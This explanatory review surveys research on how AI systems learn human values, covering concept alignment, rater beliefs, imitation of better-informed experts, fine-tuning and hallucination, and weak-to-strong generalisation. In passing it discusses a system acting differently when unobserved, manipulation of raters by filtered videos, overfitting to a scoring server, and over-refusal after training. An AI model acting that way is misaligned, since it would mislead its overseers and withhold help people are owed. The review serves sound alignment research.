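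Such a translation loses information. Suppose the system keeps track of bacteria and is talking to someone who has never heard of them. This person has the concept of being sick, and thinks sickness comes and goes unpredictably. If a patient's lungs contain a few unusual bacteria that will never cause symptoms, neither "sick" nor "not sick" is quite the right translation.

The system could avoid translating concepts by predicting what a camera in the garden would show, then working out what a person watching the video would conclude. This needs only a model of the camera and a model of the viewer. It gives the right answer as long as the video is accurate, but if someone has tampered with the camera, the system will count the trees on the screen instead of those in the garden.

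*The Pointers Problem*, an essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, traces the difficulty to people caring about things they don't observe directly, such as trees, cars and the happiness of others. The mind infers a tree, for example, from light that reaches the eye. Statisticians call an inferred quantity like this a latent variable. Wentworth argues that a person's values are a function of the latent variables in that person's own model of the world. Yet people want the things themselves, not just the belief that they have them. Someone who hopes that a missing friend is happy wants it to be true, even if they will never find out.

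People care about the world itself, not just their beliefs about it, but they define what they care about using their own model of the world. These two facts conflict when the model is wrong. Suppose someone cares about the happiness of ghosts. Persuading them that the ghosts are happy would not give them what they want, and there are no ghosts to make happy. A system that adopts this person's model will make bad predictions, while a system with a better model will have nothing in it that matches what the person values. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, a person's concepts refer to.

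Unlike "ghost", many concepts correspond to real patterns in the world. Wentworth points out that trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and that we can learn about other trees by examining one. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice this pattern, because it is useful for prediction. This is a good reason to expect a capable learner to find many everyday concepts, but a weaker reason to expect it to find concepts such as dignity or fairness, which people use more to judge the world than to predict it.

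A person's choices also can't reveal how they value things that their choices never affect, such as the happiness of people they will never meet. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, Paul de Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem: people care about much more than they can demonstrate, so an AI has to predict the rest of their values from a limited sample. Its predictions will depend on which things it treats as similar, which depends on its concepts.

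### Extending a concept to a new case

Some researchers hope to avoid part of this difficulty by teaching a system only people's factual concepts. They would train it on questions such as whether a diamond is still on its pedestal, and leave people to judge its plans by their own values. Critics object that a system could learn exactly how people use a concept today and still fail to predict how they would apply it in a new kind of situation. People adjust their concepts in such situations, partly according to what they care about.

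The concept of death has already changed in this way. For most of history, a person's heart, lungs and brain stopped working at about the same time. Ventilators then let doctors keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped. Doctors and lawmakers had to decide whether such a patient was dead, and their reasons included the burden on families and the need for donor organs. A perfect record of how people had used the word "dead" before ventilators would not have settled the question, because the old cases fitted both answers.

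If this is right, it complicates the claim by Rane and colleagues that a learner has to share people's concepts before it can learn their values. The learner would also need to know something about people's values to predict how their concepts will change.

A strong reply is that the learner can recognise that a case is new, describe the consequences in terms people already understand, and let them decide, so it doesn't have to extend the concept itself. For this to work, people have to stay safe, well informed and able to think clearly, but the concepts of safety, being well informed and clear thinking might also fail in new cases. For example, machines too small for anyone to notice might slightly alter what happens in people's brains, and people might believe they were deliberating freely when they weren't.

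Defenders of the reply argue that events people can't understand matter only if they have consequences people can understand. Suppose the machines nudge everyone towards making more paperclips. Each change in the brain looks random, but together the changes consistently favour paperclips. A system with enough information to cause or prevent this could report the pattern without explaining the machines. This seems right when the system understands the long-term effects and there is time to consult people. It helps less when the system has to act immediately or fails to detect that a case is new.

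The first commenter on Wentworth's essay suggests that the learner should study how people revise their concepts. People often discover that something they valued doesn't exist, and they have views about what to do next. Someone who stops believing in ghosts might decide to honour the memory of the dead instead, or might stop caring about the matter. The commenter wants the system to follow the revisions people would endorse on reflection, which may differ from the ones they actually make. Learning how people revise concepts then becomes part of value learning, and the system again has to tell people's values from their mistakes.

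### Does sharing concepts help a system learn values?

Sharing a language does not show that two minds share concepts. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) recounts a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", and the speaker's behaviour fits all three. The paper also describes young children who watch an adult pour equal amounts of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and then insist that the tall glass has more. A child and an adult who both want to share the juice fairly may therefore disagree about how to do it.

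Researchers often compare people and machines by which things they treat as similar. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested whether a learner whose similarity judgements match people's learns their values better. If a person tells such a learner off for stealing sweets, it should also avoid other actions the person considers similar.

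Their theory shows how this works. Suppose a rater gives shoplifting a score of −2 and taking a child's sweets a score of −1, where 0 is neutral, and the learner has to predict the score for keeping a lost wallet. Let $g$ be the similarity between the new action and each of the old ones, and $p$ the similarity between the two old ones, on a scale where identical actions have a similarity of 1. The prediction is

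$$\hat y=\frac{g\,(y_1+y_2)}{1+p}.$$

With $p=0.5$ and $g=0.75$, the learner predicts −1.5. If it treats wallets and sweets as nearly unrelated, with $g=0.1$, it predicts −0.2 and may keep the wallet. The theory implies that mistakes about how new actions relate to old ones do more harm than mistakes about how the old ones relate to each other, and the experimental results matched this prediction.

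Wynn and colleagues asked people to rate the morality of 50 short descriptions of actions, on a scale from 0 to 100, and to judge how similar the actions were. They also obtained similarity judgements for the same actions from 16 models that turn text into lists of numbers, and from several GPT models. A simple learner then used the similarities from one model at a time. In each of 1,000 rounds, it chose an action and received roughly the score people had given it. It practised on 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without feedback.

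The more closely a model's similarities matched people's, the better the learner chose in both phases, and the fewer actions it took that people had rated below 50. The researchers repeated the test with ten kinds of rating, including honesty and fairness, and the pattern held for all except difficulty. For difficulty, human-like similarities made no significant difference to performance on new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect that how difficult an action is depends too much on the individual. Human-like similarities were also no longer the best choice when the learner was rewarded for the length of the description instead, so the advantage was not just because some models were better at everything.

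In simulations, a learner using very inaccurate similarities did worse than one that ignored similarity. A learner with the wrong concepts may therefore be better off treating every case separately. However, these tests were small, and the human score for each value was an average over 20 English-speaking internet users in the United States.

### How human are the concepts of present systems?

Much of the recent evidence comes from a game in which a player sees three objects and picks the odd one out. In the largest collection, called THINGS, 12,340 people made 4.7 million choices among 1,854 objects. Researchers summarised these choices by giving each object a score on 66 features, such as being metallic or related to animals. The similarity $s_{ij}$ between two objects is the sum, over all the features, of their scores multiplied together. The probability that people treat objects $i$ and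 $j$ as the matching pair, leaving $k$ as the odd one out, is then

$$P(i,j)=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}}+e^{s_{ik}}+e^{s_{jk}}}.$$

This is the Boltzmann formula again, with similarity in place of reward. Random guessing matches a person's choice 33% of the time. Because people disagree, even a perfect model of the average person would match only about two-thirds of the choices.

In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) describe how people and vision models choose the odd one out of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they give more weight to background colour and texture. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) ran the underlying study, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which *Nature* published in November 2025. They tested seven vision models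 on three kinds of comparison, before and after training them to judge similarity as people do. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, without this training.

| What the three images show | Vision models before | Vision models after | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three very different things | 35–57% | 66–69% | 61% | 62% |
| Three things of the same kind | 41–63% | 59–63% | 61% | 66% |
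| Two things of one kind and one of another | 70–94% | 93–94% | 90% | 89% |

Some models scored higher than people because the researchers compared each model with the majority choice, which is easier to match than another individual's choice. Before training, the models differed most from people when comparing very different things. One model placed lizards close to plants and fruit with a similar texture or background, but after training it placed them near other animals.

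THINGS contains too few images to train a large vision model directly, so Muttenthaler and colleagues first used it to adjust one model, the teacher. They then trained the other models on millions of human-like choices that the teacher made about other images. After this training, the models were better at recognising a new category from a single example in 32 of 40 tests. Their choices also became less certain on the comparisons that people took longer to make.

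Newer general-purpose models still differ from people. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open model that handles text and images, on more than 450,000 odd-one-out choices from THINGS. The models matched people 37–41% of the time when they had to answer immediately and 52–55% when they could reason first, against a ceiling of 69%. The researchers then trained the models on explanations based on the feature that best accounted for each human choice, which raised agreement to 56–57%.

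In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked each of 77 open models for 35,000 judgements of similarity among 128 objects. They used these to build a map of each model's concepts, rotated and rescaled it to fit the human map as closely as possible, and measured how much of the variation in the human map it explained. The best predictor of a close fit was instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For one model, OLMo 13B, the share of variation explained rose from 30% before this training to 41% after it. Instruction tuning was also the best predictor when the researchers used 213 emotion words instead of objects.

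More capable models usually had more human-like maps, but not always. GPT-5.4's map was less human-like than those of some open models with much lower scores on standard tests. FastText, an older and far smaller system that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, did well. A system can therefore do well on this test without much understanding, and a very capable model can organise ordinary objects somewhat differently from people.

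The differences are larger in some areas than in others. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 4,442 words and found a strong match in areas such as emotion, but a weaker one for the senses and movement. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) also found that language models diverged from people on visual features. Training on images may reduce these differences, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-4's gains in the 2023 study were associated with such training, while Studdiford and colleagues found no benefit from it among their models, though only a few of those had received it.

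Figurative language is another weak point. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. This was true even in its second study, where correlations for sarcasm and Gen Z slang reached 0.55 to 0.75. Results for moral concepts are more encouraging. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models' internal activity separates kinds of moral concern much as people's judgements do, and that models learn this structure from predicting text, before any training as assistants.

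Present systems therefore share much of the way people organise familiar things. But these tests use lizards, furniture and everyday wrongs, which people have written a lot about. The argument about new cases concerns situations nobody has described yet, and a high score on familiar objects is only indirect evidence about those.

### Understanding a concept and being guided by it

Some researchers doubt that human concepts can be translated faithfully into the concepts an AI uses. To show what could go wrong, they imagine a system that predicts everything by simulating quantum fields. It could predict which sounds from its speaker would make a person nod, and which marks on an exam paper the examiner would accept, without reasoning in terms of people or agreement. To give it a human goal, someone would have to describe that goal in terms of quantum fields.

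Others reply that language models clearly understand human concepts, since they discuss them constantly. Even the imaginary system could correctly predict whether people would call something a company or accept a plan. If it can answer every such question, whether it has the concept in some deeper sense seems to make no practical difference.

The doubters answer that the difference lies in the system's goal. Suppose its owners ask it to run a company in a way they would accept after long deliberation. While somebody reviews its plans, it can predict that person's actual reaction. When nobody is there, it has to rely on whatever it learned in training to treat as acceptance. That may have matched people's reactions only in situations where someone was there to react. Their opponents see this as the ordinary problem of whether a system generalises well, with no special connection to strange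 concepts. They add that a system trained on human writing gets a lot of practice working out what people think, and that its owners could arrange for someone always to be present.

The quantum simulator is a deliberate worst case, and at least one researcher who argues from it does not expect real systems to be like it. The measurements are also evidence that it does not describe present models, which learn from human writing and organise many things much as people do. But the doubters' point about goals still holds, because a system can understand a concept without being guided by it, just as a con artist can understand trust and still abuse it.

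The experiments offer small examples of models failing to use information they have. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant made false claims despite having mostly accurate information. The Qwen models matched people's choices much better after reasoning than when they answered at once, so they had some knowledge of how people judge similarity that did not shape their immediate answers. E and colleagues also told the smallest model which feature mattered most for each human choice, but its agreement with people fell from 53% to 49%.

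In the experiments by Wynn and colleagues, the scores given to the learner were the values it was supposed to learn, so better concepts led directly to better choices. Ratings are often less reliable. A learner with fully human concepts could tell a lease summary that protects a tenant from one that pleases a tenant, but a tenant who hasn't read the lease could still rate the second higher.

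## What if the learner cannot do, or does not know, what the person can?

A rater who sees everything the learner does and shares all its concepts can still give misleading feedback by misjudging what the learner can do. Demonstrations can also mislead a learner that copies them, because an expert's actions may make sense only for someone with skill or knowledge that the learner lacks.

### Rating an action by what comes next

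In the cliff-road example from Dandekar and colleagues, the short road along the cliff is best only for a driver who is unlikely to slip. Suppose that arriving by the cliff road is worth 10, arriving by the inland road is worth 7, and going over the edge is worth −100. If the car slips over the edge with probability $p$, the cliff road is worth $10(1-p)-100p$ on average, which is more than 7 only when $p$ is below about 2.7%. A rater who watches a clip of the car turning onto the cliff road therefore has to guess how well it will drive after the clip ends.

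The usual models of raters leave no room for this guess, since the return-based model stops at the end of the clip and the regret-based model assumes perfect driving afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues propose a belief-based preference model, in which the rater imagines the learner following some policy $\pi_b$ and judges each action by its advantage:

$$A_b(s,a)=Q_b(s,a)-V_b(s).$$

$Q_b(s,a)$ is the return the rater expects if the learner takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then behaves as the rater imagines. $V_b(s)$ is the return the rater expects if the learner behaves as the rater imagines from $s$ onward. The Boltzmann formula applies to each clip's total advantage instead of its total reward.

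A rater who thinks the car slips once in a hundred trips values the cliff road at 8.9 and prefers it. If the car really slips once in ten trips, the cliff road is worth −1, and a car that follows this preference earns 8 points less than it would inland.

Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as the one that leads raters to give preferences that produce the best policy possible from training on the given comparisons. If the comparisons are unlimited and free of error, and the car can drive perfectly, raters should assume that it does. Otherwise the ideal belief depends on the car's limits. It is only a reference point in the theory, and nobody has to calculate it.

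Let $\pi^*$ be that best policy, and $\pi_\delta$ the policy that results when a rater's estimate of one action's value differs from the ideal by $\delta$. Dandekar and colleagues proved that

$$J(\pi_\delta)\;\ge\;J(\pi^*)-\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $J$ is the average return and $\gamma$ the discount factor. If the rater misjudges several actions, the largest error takes the place of $\delta$. The proof assumes that each comparison covers a single action, that raters follow their beliefs without error, and that training obeys every preference. It also assumes that the learner stores a separate choice for each situation. In a neural network, a mistaken rating in one situation can change behaviour in others, and the bound does not cover this.

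In the example, the rater overvalues the cliff road by 9.9. With $\gamma=0.9$, the loss can be at most 99, although the actual loss is 8. The limit is loose because it allows for a car that faces the same choice at every step. A refined limit accounts for how often the situation arises, and is 9.9 for a choice that comes up once, at the start. An error causes no loss if it doesn't change which road the rater prefers. For example, a rater who valued the cliff road at 6 would be wrong by 7 points but would still send the car inland.

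### Do raters' beliefs matter in practice?

Dandekar and colleagues tested the effect of wrong beliefs in a simulation. A learner crossed a seven-by-seven grid towards a goal worth 200 points, past two cliff squares that cost 200 each. Whatever it learned, it made random moves a fixed share of the time, as a stand-in for any limit on ability. A simulated rater with a belief about that share, right or wrong, supplied the preferences. The table gives the average return after training:

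| Rater's belief about random moves | Actual share 0% | Actual share 10% | Actual share 30% | Actual share 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns, but the learner that moved at random 10% of the time earned 3.11 when the rater thought it flawless and only 1.47 when the rater was right. This suggests that the ideal belief can differ from the accurate one, which is consistent with the theorem because the theory defines the ideal belief by its results. A smaller error could also do more harm than a larger one. When half the learner's moves were random, a rater who believed the share was 10% did more damage than one who believed it was 0%. Still, raters who assumed too much skill taught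 the clumsier learners to walk near the cliffs, and those learners often fell off.

Dandekar and colleagues also ran a study to see whether people's preferences depend on such beliefs. They recruited 259 people to compare clips from a driving simulator. One group first watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. The driving was always legal, but in each pair the car drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. In one pair, the car overtook a slow driver in one clip and stayed behind in the other.

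The researchers removed people who failed attention checks, evened up the groups to 46 people each, and counted only answers given with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the person who saw the good driving. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

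The crash may have made people warier of fast driving in general, but those who saw it wrote more critical comments about the car's skills, as scored by GPT-4, which suggests that their view of this car had changed. The study didn't train a car on the answers, so it doesn't show how much better a car would drive if its raters had accurate beliefs.

Dandekar and colleagues advise developers to tell raters about the learner's known limitations, such as an unusually wide turning circle, and to alternate rating with training so that raters keep seeing how the latest version behaves. But alternating can mislead raters, who need to judge what the finished learner will be able to do. Someone who has just watched an early, clumsy version may mark down manoeuvres the final one could handle.

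Videos can mislead raters as well as correct their beliefs. For example, a company could hide its car's failures to make people prefer faster driving. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish informing from manipulating by whether the examples represent what the learner really does, so they recommend showing an unfiltered sample of its current behaviour.

### Copying someone who has inside information

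When an AI learns from demonstrations, problems often arise because the expert knows something the learner doesn't. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) imagine two boxes, one with a prize inside and the other with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A learner studies recordings of the expert's choices, which don't show what the expert knew. When its own turn comes, the learner picks a box at random, so it has a 50% chance of finding the prize. But it predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, because the chosen box always held it in the recordings.

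The learner has taken its own choice as evidence of something only the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The remedy is to treat the learner's own action as an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, which has consequences but carries no information about what was already true. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact and $o$ the outcome. The correct update is

$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\;\propto\;P(o\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta).$$

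The mistaken update multiplies the right-hand side by $P(a\mid\theta)$, the probability that an expert who knew $\theta$ would have chosen $a$.

Suppose the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The learner starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best, tries the third one and wins nothing. Under the mistaken update, the third machine gets a weight of $0.6\times0.25=0.15$ and each of the others gets $0.1\times0.75=0.075$, so the learner's confidence in the third machine rises to 33% after a loss. Under the correct update, it falls to 8%. Ortega and colleagues show three simulated runs of twenty plays for each learner. The mistaken learner settled on a wrong machine in two of its runs, while the corrected learner found the best machine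 in all three.

Recordings alone are not enough to teach the correction. An expert who is present can say what they would do after each of the learner's choices, but a recording shows only what followed the expert's own choices. Another recording may start with the learner's choice but come from an expert who knew something else, so collecting more recordings does not solve the problem. However, the problem shrinks when the learner can infer most of what the expert knew from its own observations.

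Even a learner that interprets its own actions correctly can copy the wrong behaviour. In an example from Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, there are four doors. The first needs a code, which the learner could find by trial and error, and is worth 1 point. The other three open freely. One of them is worth 2 points and the other two cost 2 points each, and their positions change every time. The expert knows the positions and always earns 2. A learner that copies the expert opens one of the three free doors at random and averages

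$$\frac{2-2-2}{3}\approx-0.67.$$

The best policy for someone without the expert's knowledge is to use the coded door and earn 1, but the expert never demonstrates this.

Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the expert's policy and the imitator's the imitation gap. They proved that a perfect imitator averages out whatever it can't observe:

$$\pi_{\text{imitator}}(o)=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{expert}}(S)\mid f(S)=o\big].$$

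Here $S$ is the full situation and $f(S)$ is the part the learner sees. Whenever the learner sees $o$, it takes each action as often as the expert does on average across all situations that look like $o$. The example of the doors shows that averaging the expert's good decisions in this way can produce a bad one.

Inferring the expert's goal instead of copying the expert's actions might not help. An expert who always opens the best door shows only that the other doors are worth less, so the learner can't tell from the demonstrations that the coded door is better than the two that subtract points.

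Training by trial and error after the imitation may not help much either. The learner would have to stop opening the free doors and then find the code by chance, so Weihs and colleagues argue that it would do better to skip the imitation. Their method has the learner imitate the expert only in situations where it can reproduce the expert's choices from what it sees, and learn from reward everywhere else. This worked better than imitation or trial and error alone across a range of simulated tasks, but it requires a reward function, which value learning usually lacks. They also found that learners did better with teachers whose view of the task was closest to their own.

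*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of this research, borrows a rule from robotics that a teacher's private information is safe if the learner can work it out from what it will observe in use. For example, a driving system that had the exact layout of each scene successfully taught another that had only a camera but could recover the layout from the image.

### Solutions written with the answer in view

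Language models show the same gap when their teacher has already seen the answer. The teacher in these experiments is usually another copy of the model, not a person. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a small reasoning model on 800 of its own correct solutions to maths problems, written either unaided or with a correct solution in view. After training on the unaided solutions, the model scored 51.0% on AIME24, a set of thirty competition problems, close to its original 54.8%. After training on the guided solutions, it scored 20.2%. The guided solutions also cut its score on MATH500, a larger test, from 92% to 66%.

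Every solution in both sets was correct, but the guided ones were about a sixth as long and contained far fewer words such as "wait" and "maybe". A writer who can see the answer doesn't need to doubt a step or try another approach. The trained model copied this confidence without having the answer that justified it. The guided solutions differed in other ways too, but *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a more direct test of the role of doubt. Training the same model on its own reasoning, with expressions of doubt suppressed, lowered its AIME24 score from 50% to 30%. Robert and Qader warn that a single problem on this test shifts the score by more than three points, so the MATH500 result is stronger evidence.

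The effect depends on the task and on what the teacher sees. Kim and colleagues note that in chemistry, training with a better-informed teacher made answers shorter and more accurate. In a comparison described by Robert and Qader, the student scored 59.5 when the teacher had the final answer and 63.0 when the teacher had no extra information. The score rose to 71.3 when the teacher had step-by-step hints without the worked calculations. Such hints can convey a method that the student can use by itself.

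A learner may also stop looking for information that its teacher was given. *Look Before You LEAP* (2026) examines models that learn to answer questions about images from a teacher that sees a close-up of the relevant part. The original model used its zoom tool on every question, while the trained models used it on 7% to 59% of them.

### Training on facts the model does not know

People who write example answers for a language model have knowledge that the model lacks. Researchers had long suspected that training on answers that draw on this knowledge teaches the model to make things up, since it learns to state facts it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on one Google model, PaLM 2-S. They asked the model factual questions repeatedly and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave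 the right answer. They then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion. After long training on unknown facts alone, it correctly answered 56% of the questions it had reliably got right before, compared with 96% when training stopped early. Unknown facts did almost no harm when training stopped early because the model had not yet learned most of them.

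Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" also helped. With a half-and-half mixture, the model answered 56% to 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right, however long the training lasted. Without the replacement, it answered every question, and its accuracy fell from 43% to 39% as training went on. Accuracy was higher with the replacement partly because the model skipped difficult questions.

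In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) confirmed the effect on newer models but revised the explanation. Accuracy on familiar facts fell by about 15 percentage points as the models learned unknown ones, and stayed stable when the training data contained only known facts. To find the cause, they taught a model invented facts that placed made-up locations in real countries. Some locations had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. The model learned both kinds completely. With 10,000 invented facts, its accuracy on familiar facts fell 10 points when the locations had realistic names and 2 points when they had codes. With a million, it fell 39 points with realistic names and at most 4 with codes.

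If the model were mainly copying a habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds of fact should have done similar harm. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things, so learning about Bergadena disturbs what the model has stored about Milan. When they penalised the model for drifting from its earlier predictions, it learned the new facts almost as well and the loss shrank from 15 points to about 2.

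In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) also found that similarity matters. In their tests with invented biographies, errors spread most easily between similarly worded questions. A few facts unknown to the model did more harm when the training data contained no known facts about the same topic, such as people's university subjects. Adding a few known facts near the end of training repaired much of the damage.

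Kaplan and colleagues measured how much a model forgets. Copying may matter more for questions whose answers the model never knew. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, studied this with real example answers from a public collection. They split the answers into separate claims and tested which ones a small model could already recall. Then they built three training sets with different shares of known claims but the same prompts and the same 302 refusals to answer. Afterwards they asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people:

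| Known claims in the training answers | Refusals | Claims that sources supported | Total supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 52% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 40% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39% | 3,680 |

The models were trained on the same number of refusals, 302, so that number can't explain why one model refused 214 times and another 4 times. A likely reason is that the refusals could teach a model when to decline only if the other training answers stayed within what it knew. The half-and-half set reduced accuracy almost as much as the set with no known claims, so removing some of the unknown claims may not be enough. But the most accurate model also gave the fewest correct facts in total. In a related test, Becker and colleagues found that a model trained this way sometimes refused questions it should have answered.

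## Can a learner become better than its raters?

In those experiments, the teacher knew things that the learner did not. The opposite case becomes more important as AI systems overtake the people who rate them. A learner that already understands a task may need ratings only to find out what people want, and could then do the task better than its raters. Researchers study this possibility by training a more capable model only on a weaker model's labels. In weak-to-strong generalisation, the more capable model becomes more accurate than its weaker supervisor.

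### The original experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the idea at OpenAI. To study how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves, they put a small language model in the person's place. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. This ceiling lets them calculate the share of the performance gap recovered:

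$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{learner}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}.$$

In one test, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. A newer vision model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels. The model trained on AlexNet's labels therefore closed 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between AlexNet and the model trained on correct labels, or 41.5%.

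The main tests used language models from the GPT-4 family. The largest was trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. On 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, common sense and ethics, the learners recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest learners often recovered more than half.

A simple change to the training helped a great deal on these questions. Burns and colleagues trained the learner towards a mixture of the supervisor's answer and its own current answer. Suppose the supervisor gives an 80% chance that a statement is true, the learner leans towards false, and the learner's own answer gets three-quarters of the weight. The training target is then

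$$0.25\times 0.8+0.75\times 0=0.2,$$

so the learner moves towards "false" despite the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest learner, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method depends on the learner usually being right when it disagrees, since it also protects the learner's own mistakes.

In chess, the models had to find the best move in a puzzle. Learners with the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the performance gap, while those only slightly larger than their supervisors could recover more than 40% of it. Burns and colleagues therefore tried a chain, in which each model taught a somewhat larger one. In chess, this worked better than having the smallest model teach the largest directly, but it helped only a little on the language questions and not at all on the third task.

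That third task was reward modelling, the closest of the three to learning what people value. The models had to predict which of several ChatGPT answers people preferred. Learners usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. For example, if a supervisor predicted 60% of people's choices and the ceiling was 75%, recovering 10% of the gap would bring the learner to 61.5%.

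Recovery rose by 10 to 20 percentage points when the researchers first trained the learner to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which answers people preferred. It reached 30% to 40% when they also stopped training at the best moment, but they needed the correct labels to find that moment.

The "correct" labels in this task were people's recorded preferences. A learner that recovered the whole gap would predict raters' preferences, including their mistakes, as well as a model trained on their ratings. The task can therefore show whether a learner predicts people better than a small model does, but not whether its judgment is better than theirs. Burns and colleagues also measured only the accuracy of the reward models. They did not train a chatbot against one, the step that can turn a slight bias into a strong habit.

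Later work reported much higher recovery on chat preferences. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which a model with half a billion parameters supervised one with four billion. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

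The copies of Claude could submit their attempts to a scoring server, and calculating the share recovered requires correct labels. People supervising a system that has overtaken them would not have such a server. Anthropic warns of overfitting to the measure, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production. The 97% is therefore stronger evidence that a good method existed for this dataset than that anyone has a general method.

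### Which mistakes the learner inherits

A model trained to copy a supervisor can do better than the supervisor. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) builds on work by Charikar and colleagues to give an exact explanation for a simple kind of learner, called a projection learner. This learner finds the weighted sum of its own features that comes closest to the supervisor's answers. It inherits the supervisor's errors that such a sum can represent and filters out the rest.

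Suppose a learner estimates rents from the size and age of each flat, and true rents depend only on these. It learns from the guesses of a letting agent, who guesses too high for flats with blue doors and too low for the others, by amounts that cancel out. If blue doors are equally common among flats of every size and age, the learner does not pick up this error, because no combination of size and age can reproduce it. But if the agent also guesses too high for old flats and too low for new ones, the learner can represent that error perfectly and will copy it.

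Let $e$ be the supervisor's error, $e_{\parallel}$ the part the learner can represent and $e_{\perp}$ the part it can't. With enough data, the mean squared errors are

$$\text{supervisor}=\lVert e_{\parallel}\rVert^2+\lVert e_{\perp}\rVert^2,\qquad \text{learner}=A+\lVert e_{\parallel}\rVert^2.$$

$A$ is the error the learner would have even with correct labels, because its features can't fully capture the truth. In the rent example, $A$ is zero. Suppose the agent's squared error is 5, with 1 coming from the age of the flats and 4 from the doors. The learner's error is then 1. If instead 4 comes from age and 1 from the doors, the agent is just as accurate, but the learner's error is 4.

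The learner can also end up worse than its supervisor. If $A$ is 2, the errors in the two cases are 3 and 6, compared with the agent's 5. Learning from the supervisor is an improvement only when the errors the learner filters out are larger than its own unavoidable error.

This explanation is less reassuring for large neural networks, which can represent almost anything. A learner whose features also included door colour would copy both of the agent's errors. Burns and colleagues point out that a model trained on unlimited weak labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly, and so recover none of the gap. If large models do better than that, something other than missing features must be preventing them from copying.

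### Why capable learners do not copy everything

A limited supply of labels can help a learner become better than its raters. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a learner with the same features and training method as its supervisor. They proved that the learner can still become more accurate than the supervisor if it sees an intermediate number of the supervisor's labels. With too few labels, it learns too little about the task, and with too many, it has enough information to reproduce the supervisor's noise.

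They then gave the learner more features than its supervisor. Whichever is scarcer, labels or features, determines how much of the supervisor's error passes to the learner. Collecting more labels helps when features are scarce, but eventually destroys the learner's advantage when labels are scarce. These proofs cover linear models, but Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues in which adding more labels from a weaker teacher also eventually removed the gain.

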